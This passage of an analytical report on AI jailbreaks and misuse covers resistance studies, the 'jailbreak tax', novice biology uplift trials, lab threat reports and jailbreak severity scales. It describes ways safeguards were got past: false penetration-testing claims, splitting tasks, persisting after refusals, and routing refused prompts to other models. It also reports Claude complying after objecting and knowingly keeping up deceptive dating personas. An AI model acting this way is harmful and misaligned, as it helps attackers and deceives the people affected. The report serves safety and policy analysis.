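The forecast for people is doubtful. A person who finds one weakness can reuse it on many other requests, but the four automated methods in the study did not do this. The UK institute's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in 2026, long after models had become very good at academic tests.

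Ability also can't fully explain how hard a model is to break. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because Meta had trained them heavily to refuse. The UK institute found that ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance between models. Panfilov and colleagues report 83% for a similar comparison, but they left out the four Llama models and included some very weak targets, which may explain much of the gap. Among leading models, which are closer in ability, the effort a lab puts into safeguards probably matters more.

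Special training may also turn a weak model into a strong attacker. An updated edition of the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger ones. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve might miss such cases, but note that attackers trained against one model often do poorly against newer ones.

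An attacker's success correlated most strongly with its scores in social sciences such as psychology, and less with its scores in science and engineering. This fits the idea that getting an answer and understanding it take different abilities, though it doesn't prove that persuasiveness causes success.

### The jailbreak tax

An answer that gets past the safeguards may be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a model loses when an attack makes it answer. Few people can judge whether instructions for a bomb are correct, so the researchers used harmless questions. They trained or instructed Llama models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, attacked the models with eight kinds of jailbreak, and graded the answers.

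They define the tax as

(normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) ÷ normal accuracy

and count only the questions that the model answered, so that refusals don't affect the result. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. One attack, in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, imposed a tax of about 91%. The model then got only about 8% of its answers right, perhaps partly because rewriting a question can lose details needed to solve it.

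Other attacks barely reduced the accuracy of the answers. Many-shot jailbreaking was one of these, although it worked on fewer than 20% of the biology questions in one test. There was no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. The loss of accuracy was not smaller for larger models or greater on harder problems.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead reworded mathematics problems to be about bombs and other dangerous subjects, so that Claude's own safety training made it refuse. Unusual wording might itself cause mistakes, so they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions for comparison. The largest tax on Claude was 26%.

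Newer models can still lose a lot of accuracy when jailbroken. Two of the disguises Cunningham and colleagues studied imposed taxes of 57% and 34% on Claude Opus 4's answers to science questions. But OpenAI's best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol imposed a tax of less than 1% on cybersecurity tasks, and some of the UK institute's jailbreaks imposed no apparent tax. Labs therefore can't count on the tax to protect them from skilled attackers.

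The accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken hinders novices more than experts. If a plan has ten steps and each independently has an 80% chance of being right, all ten will be right only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). An expert can find and correct the errors, but a novice may not notice them until the plan fails.

### What novices can do with a model's help

Even an accurate answer may add little to what people can find or do without it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that stood in for making a virus from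 its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial did not test safeguards.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with access to models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that models don't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter, raising it 2.6-fold, or anything in between.

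The group with models did slightly better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059), and they finished about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached that step. An analysis added after the trial combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility of no benefit.

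The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong reagents, and novices had trouble getting accurate help with these details. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show the physical steps. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and its supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

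Novices gained far more from models on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and programming tasks. With models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

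Novices using models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor any novices who had longer. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, which suggests that people who were better at using models could have gained more.

In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dangerous biology despite the models' safeguards. This is worrying, but it is better evidence that the safeguards of the time let through much useful biology than that novices could jailbreak the models. The participants were answering test questions, many of which the models might have answered without a jailbreak. They also used the models through the study's own platform, which may not have had every safeguard of the finished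 products.

The two studies are compatible, because knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work. Both used models from around mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held Hong's participants back, and people may have become better at using AI, so the results could understate what a novice can do now.

### Whom safeguards stop and whom they delay

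Safeguards are most likely to stop people who give up easily. Someone acting on impulse may stop after a refusal, and even GPT-3.5 refused every plain request in Yu's experiment. This protection depends on the model recognising the request as harmful, and it does little if another chatbot will answer.

How far a persistent amateur gets depends heavily on the model. Copied techniques and automated attackers mostly fail against the best-defended systems, and the lab may close the account before one succeeds. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would barely delay such a person outside biology. An amateur who wanted a biological weapon would still lack the laboratory skills and materials. In hacking, a model acting as an agent can do much of the practical work, so skill at prompting gets an amateur further than it does in biology.

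Safeguards may matter most for people who have the expertise to cause harm but can't jailbreak a model. A trained biologist can recognise a good answer and act on it, so a model without safeguards could help a biologist more than it helped Hong's novices. Jailbreaking skill is also easier to get from others than years of laboratory training. A forum, a hired specialist or an automated attacker might supply it, though this could take a long time against the best-defended models. Neither Yu's experiment nor Hong's trial tested such people, because Yu's experts knew about prompting and Hong's participants were new to the laboratory.

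Well-funded groups can buy both kinds of expertise, open new accounts and start again whenever a lab fixes a weakness. If they are as skilled as the UK institute's testers, a jailbreak might take them hours or weeks, much less time than preparing a major attack. Safeguards mainly delay these groups, and the value of that delay depends on whether the lab notices the attempts in time to act.

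## Recorded cases of misuse

The most detailed records of real misuse come from AI companies, which investigate suspicious accounts and publish some of what they find. Many of the users they describe lied about their purpose, split up the work, reworded a refused request, or asked for something that looked harmless, and didn't need an elaborate jailbreak.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. It named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins.

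The hackers wrote a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave these to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Besides dividing the work, the only adversarial prompting they needed was to tell Claude that they worked for cybersecurity companies and were testing defences.

A false claim to be testing security is hard to block because real security testers say the same thing. The Spokesman-Review describes a 2026 test in which researchers at LayerX, a security company, got Claude to attack a network by saying they were doing penetration testing. The method still worked weeks after LayerX reported it to Anthropic.

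Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attacking. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. These figures measure effort, so they understate the importance of the people who chose the targets.

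Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so they had to check its results. The deception may not have caused these errors, since models also make things up for honest users.

The sustained activity eventually alerted Anthropic, which spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. By then the hackers had stolen data, and they had apparently handed their access to some networks over to other teams. Banning the Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the networks.

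Outsiders can check little of this account because Anthropic did not name the victims, list the internet addresses the hackers used, or explain how it arrived at its figure of 80 to 90%. It called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". That description is generous, since people approved the main steps. Anthropic's later reports have drawn similar doubts. The National (2026) quotes a user on X complaining that the company keeps making claims that "cannot be verified".

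### Data extortion with a coding agent

In July 2025 a criminal Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' data unless they paid, instead of encrypting their files as ransomware gangs do. Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot* (2025) puts the highest demands at about half a million dollars.

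Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that one person could now do what would once have taken a team. He was speaking of people who were already sophisticated. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written, so AI does not help only experts.

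The security company Tenable (2025) notes that the 17 organisations had been hit by the time Anthropic closed the accounts. Anthropic then built a classifier to catch similar activity sooner. It announced the classifier in late August, and GTG-1002 was active by mid-September. The classifier may have helped expose that group, but it did not prevent the break-ins.

### Ordinary requests in OpenAI's reports

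By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Many requests from such users are for routine office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They had ChatGPT write code to log in to social media sites automatically, extract usernames from text and format data for spreadsheets. A marketing agency might ask for the same things, so these requests would not need a jailbreak.

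In February 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers, Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). One group of scammers in Cambodia posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, using both prompts typed by hand and an automated chatbot. A friendly message to a lonely stranger is harmless unless the sender is lying, and the model usually can't check whether the sender is.

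### How users got past Claude's refusals

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes in unusual detail what Claude refused and what the users did next.

An Iranian group building malware had little success when it asked openly, since Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests. The group did better by splitting the work into ordinary web-development tasks and spreading them over later, smaller sessions. With Claude's help it made fake login pages and a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. Researchers had predicted this weakness from laboratory experiments on splitting up tasks in this way, which is known as decomposition.

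A group of weapons engineers in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket and for missiles, one of which they hoped would fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but the engineers hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. The engineers already had the hardware and knew how to use it, but they lacked programmers and used Claude instead.

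Other users persisted after Claude refused or objected. Claude refused to write a report for a user linked to a Chinese police academy, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic acknowledges that in a related case Claude complied over many sessions without intervention. When Claude called a document about a Malaysian politician defamatory, the user negotiated milder wording and kept pursuing the same goal.

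Refusals still prevented some of the worst uses. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist settled for claims from anonymous sources. Claude helped with translation and recruitment messages for a Chinese operation that was trying to recruit informants in Syria, but declined to help with covert interrogation.

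Some operations needed no trick visible in a single conversation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks, Claude exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, who believed the people were real and paid to keep chatting. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

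In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and produces a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Two Iranian surveillance units also used Claude. It refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic says its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software.

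### Moving to a less guarded model

When one model refuses a request, the user can try another model. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Its developer had set it up so that prompts Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model. Claude wrote much of the code that later improved this switching, because the developer described the problem to it as excessive refusals.

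Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to the platform. The operator returned within days, and the virus research continued. The classifier had blocked the original requests, but Claude later helped edit documents from the research. The documents described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain, which may have made the work look less dangerous.

Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block work on making bird flu viruses more dangerous, so a researcher working on bird flu planned experiments with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are older or smaller and have looser safeguards. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with these models over several weeks. Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model could have given. If that is right, the safeguards reduced what the researcher gained but did not stop the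 work.

These may not be cases of misuse. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm. Similar research can lead to vaccines, and by design, the classifiers allowed three other projects in the report, on toxins and on a family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and that the most capable biology models should go only to vetted users.

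Switching models is common outside biology too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusive users may rely on different models at different stages of an operation. Sometimes they switch to get a missing capability rather than to avoid refusals. The dating studio, for example, used another company's model to make profile pictures, which Claude could not do. People who want no refusals can download an open model and remove its safeguards with a tool called Heretic. Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, told the New York Times that removing safeguards was very complicated a year earlier and now requires only a phone.

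### Evidence of deliberate jailbreaking

The clearest record of a systematic search for adversarial prompts comes from commercial copying. Some AI companies train their own models on Claude's answers and also want its reasoning, which Anthropic tries to conceal. One unnamed lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract that reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Although the lab wanted to copy Claude's abilities rather than plan an attack, the episode shows that a well-funded organisation will test thousands of prompts and reuse the few that work, much as professional red-teamers do.

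There is less evidence that violent or criminal groups use jailbreaks. Gleave and his co-author write that Russian cybercriminals have already used them for hacking. This is plausible, but the most relevant lab reports don't confirm it. OpenAI (2025) reports banning accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminals, who were using ChatGPT to develop tools for stealing passwords and hiding malware. They may not have needed a jailbreak, since the Iranian group got far by splitting up its requests. Anthropic's 2026 report describes several Russian-speaking hacking groups and their tools at length but doesn't mention any of them jailbreaking Claude. The company might have left such details out to avoid teaching others.

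Gleave also cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with repairing weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks. If true, this would be among the most serious cases on record, but the report is second-hand and would not show how often the jailbreaks worked or whether they changed the outcome of an attack. In an official test, the GAO found that four chatbots gave its investigators plans for violence, which nobody intended to carry out.

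The table compares seven of the better-documented cases.

| User | Skill | Method | Outcome | How it was stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Professional hacking team | False purpose and divided tasks | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | Monitoring, then bans |
| GTG-2002 | Experienced criminal | Coding agent used against victims' networks | At least 17 organisations hit | Bans |
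| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Experts in weapons hardware | Hidden purpose and divided tasks | One rocket test, apparently a failure | Bans, though they had already built tools that work offline |
| User linked to a police academy | Student | Further prompting after a refusal | Ten citizens named for "control" | Bans |
| Dating-app studio | Commercial developers | Ordinary role-play instructions | At least 25,000 people deceived | Bans |
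| Consultant in Mali | Software consultant | Requests to build surveillance software | Platform in use by the intelligence service | Ban, with no effect on the finished platform |
| Virology platform | Developers serving professional scientists | Refused prompts sent to other models | Research continued | Bans, but access resumed within days |

### What the labs can and cannot see

In June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking over the previous year. It scored each user's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's intentions and skill, the model's contribution and the possible damage. Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of its variance.

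The sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught, so this doesn't show that skill matters little among attackers in general. Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts misuse a model, and the lab catches 90 of the novices and 20 of the experts. Novices would then make up 82% of the attackers in its records, though they are only half of all attackers. The experts it caught might also be the careless ones. Guru and colleagues narrowed the sample further by choosing accounts with enough detail to classify.

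The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous. Guru and colleagues saw more of them asking for help inside networks they had already entered, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in risk scores.

Tips from outside show that the labs miss some misuse, or at least find it late. An investigative group told Anthropic about the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted Anthropic to another in Kenya. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a Cambodian group running investment, romance and gambling scams. Nobody can work out from these examples how much misuse the labs never find, because there is no complete list of cases to compare them with.

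A lab sees only what passes through its own models. Anthropic can see a user draft an article or write an exploit, but it relies on other companies, researchers or victims to learn what happened afterwards. Stolen access makes misuse harder to detect. One French-speaking activist used other customers' stolen credentials to get into the systems of at least 14 political and related organisations, and the activist's traffic blended in with the rightful owners'.

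An operation can use a model and still achieve little. A French advertising company used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages. The company published at least 8,913 articles, most of which attracted little visible interest from real readers. Measuring this operation by counting banned networks or harmful answers would greatly overstate its effect.

The labs choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and "aren't typical misuse", so they are a poor basis for estimating how common each method is. The company also has reasons to make its models look powerful and its monitoring look effective. WDBO (2026), an American broadcaster, points out that Anthropic published the report while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced that he was resigning over safety.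 Admissions that count against the company, such as Claude's compliance with Chinese security officials, are therefore more convincing than its claims of success.

Other evidence supports parts of the 2026 report. Anthropic says Russian spies hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, and Microsoft had described the same method in July. Unlike the account of GTG-1002, the report also lists web domains and other technical traces that outsiders can investigate. They can use these traces to confirm that an operation existed, but not to see how Claude responded to particular prompts, because only Anthropic has those records.

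Only one of Anthropic's misuse cases involved Claude Fable 5 or the Mythos models, and it was an attempt at copying. Anthropic attributes the lack of hacking cases partly to these models' stronger safeguards. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable 5 came out only in June 2026 and the Mythos models were never open to the public. There was therefore less time for attackers to misuse the models and for Anthropic to notice.

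A ban shows that the lab detected something, possibly long after the harm occurred. Someone in Bangladesh who produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Bans can make such work slower and more expensive, but the number of bans doesn't measure how many people gave up.

The absence of a known catastrophe does not show that safeguards work either. Suppose 100 groups a year try to use AI for a catastrophic attack, and safeguards and other obstacles leave each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then about 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰). It is also 90% if there are no safeguards but only one group a year tries, with a 10% chance of success. To tell these situations apart, someone would have to know how many capable groups are trying, which cannot be learned from the labs' reports.

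## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the rating of jailbreaks

A government that learns of a jailbreak has to judge how serious it is before anyone knows whether criminals will use it. The US government did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, alongside the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government several times before the release and met no objection. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

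Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. under export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls this the first use of US export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

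### What Amazon's researchers obtained

Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic had described the method as little more than asking the model to read and repair a particular codebase. Nolan describes the result as restricted information about cyberattacks. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a list of flaws can help someone repair a program or attack it.

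Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest models.

These tests are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence that the method was harmless. Someone could have used the same prompts on better-protected software, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Haiku can't. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the flaws in the report. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the weaker models searched the code unaided or had help finding the right place to look, which would have made the task much easier.

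The exploit code is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that the bypass involved only routine defensive work. The company's published list of cybersecurity uses puts exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The safeguards apparently missed something they were supposed to stop, even if an attacker could have got the same code from a weaker model.

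Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Her opinion carries more weight than Anthropic's, though Anthropic chose whom to consult. Amazon said it does not share details of its discussions with governments, so much of what the public knows about the report comes from Anthropic, which was losing sales while its best model was unavailable.

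Amazon's interests were more mixed. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so the warning could have cost it money, but it also makes competing models. Nolan could not determine whether Amazon had tested Fable 5 on its own initiative, although a source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

### The government's reasons

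David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, gave the administration's version on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government imposed the controls reluctantly. Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort.

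A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic knew roughly what the jailbreak method was but says nobody told it why the method threatened national security. The company acknowledged receiving verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and Amodei reportedly argued with officials about how serious it was.

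One possible reason was espionage. Nolan, citing Semafor, reports that the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the method. Semafor could not determine what evidence supported this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations.

Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" by dismissing the finding as isolated. The source said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

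The order was poorly matched to the problem. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have left Fable 5 available to Americans, and an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. It also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and which Anthropic supplied only to chosen partners. Export controls may simply have been the quickest legal power available.

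Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Earlier in 2026, the administration had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Anthropic objected to the use of its models in autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and challenged the designation in court. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the suspension. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

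### Any bypass, or only a dangerous one

Anthropic accepted that Amazon's researchers had found a bypass but argued that it wasn't serious enough to justify withdrawing the model. It wrote in a statement, "We suspect that perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider." It also argued that no leading company could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

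Officials did not hold every company to the strictest standard. One told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos, and that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release. On this view, the safeguards on Fable 5 mattered more than those on other chatbots because nothing else kept the public from using Mythos-level hacking abilities. Even a small flaw in them was therefore worrying, whether or not anyone had yet used it to get dangerous output.

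Each side therefore had a reasonable point about a different question. Anthropic compared the answers the jailbreak had produced with what other models could do. The government seems to have been more concerned about what the same method, or a similar one, might produce next. A short pause could have helped settle that concern by giving testers time to try the method on harder targets. The same concern would have been a weak reason for an indefinite withdrawal, because testers can always suspect that another jailbreak exists.

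A judgement of acceptable harm should also include the harm done by the suspension. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software also lost access to it, and the government did not approve its return to a set of US organisations until 26 June.

### The new classifier and its cost

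Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that method in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers it misses may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The old and new safeguards were also examined by researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for the redeployed model in its fixed tests in July.

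The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic does not say how many more, so outsiders can't judge how much usefulness it gave up for the extra protection. Fable 5 also came with a requirement that Anthropic keep customers' data for 30 days. The company says it needs these records to investigate jailbreaks, but admits the policy has hurt it with customers.

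Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit. The new classifier may therefore do little to prevent the tasks in Amazon's report. It is useful mainly if the method would also have worked on harder tasks that only Fable 5 could do, a possibility Anthropic had played down.

### A separate claim by Pliny the Liberator

Shortly after the release, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous figure well known for jailbreaking AI models, also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. This claim was unrelated to Amazon's report. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described using several AI agents to develop the prompts. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt.

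Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its main safeguards. It argued that the classifiers were still working, that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous material. Outsiders can't check this review, because only Anthropic has the records. The screenshots don't establish much either, since an answer about explosives can be anything from a schoolbook explanation to working instructions.

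Anthropic wanted to reserve the word "jailbreak" for attacks that defeat the classifiers and give meaningful help with serious harm. It later proposed comparing jailbreaks by grading their severity, which avoids some of the argument over definitions.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic outlined its proposal on 30 June and published a fuller draft after Fable 5 returned. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft covers only cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on four axes:

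- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same method works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the method.

The total score puts a jailbreak at one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were three times as serious, a critical jailbreak would be 27 times as serious as a low one (3 × 3 × 3).

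Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the risk, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities themselves. A jailbreak that works on ten times as many targets might do ten times the damage. But adding also lets convenience make up for a modest gain in capability, so a public trick that helps attackers slightly could get the same total as a secret method that gets expert-level hacking out of the model.

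Two rules limit this problem. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. The total also sets only a minimum level, which graders may raise if they think the formula understates the danger, for example because the weakness would take a long time to repair or because an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others.

According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, weaker models could do everything the jailbreak got Fable 5 to do. If so, the jailbreak's capability gain would be zero, and the finding that led to Fable 5's suspension would be rated only informational. Someone who thought the same method might work on harder targets would have reason to score it higher. The scale makes this disagreement easier to state, but settling it would still require more testing.

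### The same flaw at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a real flaw in a free component that many programs used to record their activity. Attackers could take control of a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The flaw became public in December 2021.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 to find Log4Shell, when no other tool could. The capability gain would be high, but if the method worked only on this flaw, it would score zero for breadth. With invented scores of 4 for capability gain, 2 for ease and 1 for discoverability, the total would be 7. Graders could then raise the level, because the draft mentions new, hard-to-find critical flaws in widely used software as a reason to do so.

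Suppose that someone uses the same jailbreak today and gets the same answer. Every security scanner can now detect Log4Shell, so the capability gain for an attacker is zero. The jailbreak drops to CJS-0, and the three points for ease and discoverability no longer count.

Some other schemes ignore this difference. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI, gives a score out of ten:

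10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV and BM are the shares of companies and models that the jailbreak works on, RT is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and FD is the fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95. By the same formula, one that worked perfectly on every subject but only on a single model would score lower, at 6.65, even if that model were Mythos 5 and the others were far less capable. The formula is better suited to measuring how widespread a weakness is than how much harm it could do.

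### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a framework for rating jailbreaks. It closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3, that combine into a final rating from low to critical.

| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
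|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly knowledgeable person to guide it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs costly computing, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

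Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the result. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary measures, such as a company's usage policies and standard ratings for software flaws, should deal with it.

The ease-of-discovery score could understate the threat from well-funded attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's testers had inside information when they broke GPT-5.6, so their methods might score low on this factor. An intelligence service might still find the same methods without that information, given more time and money.

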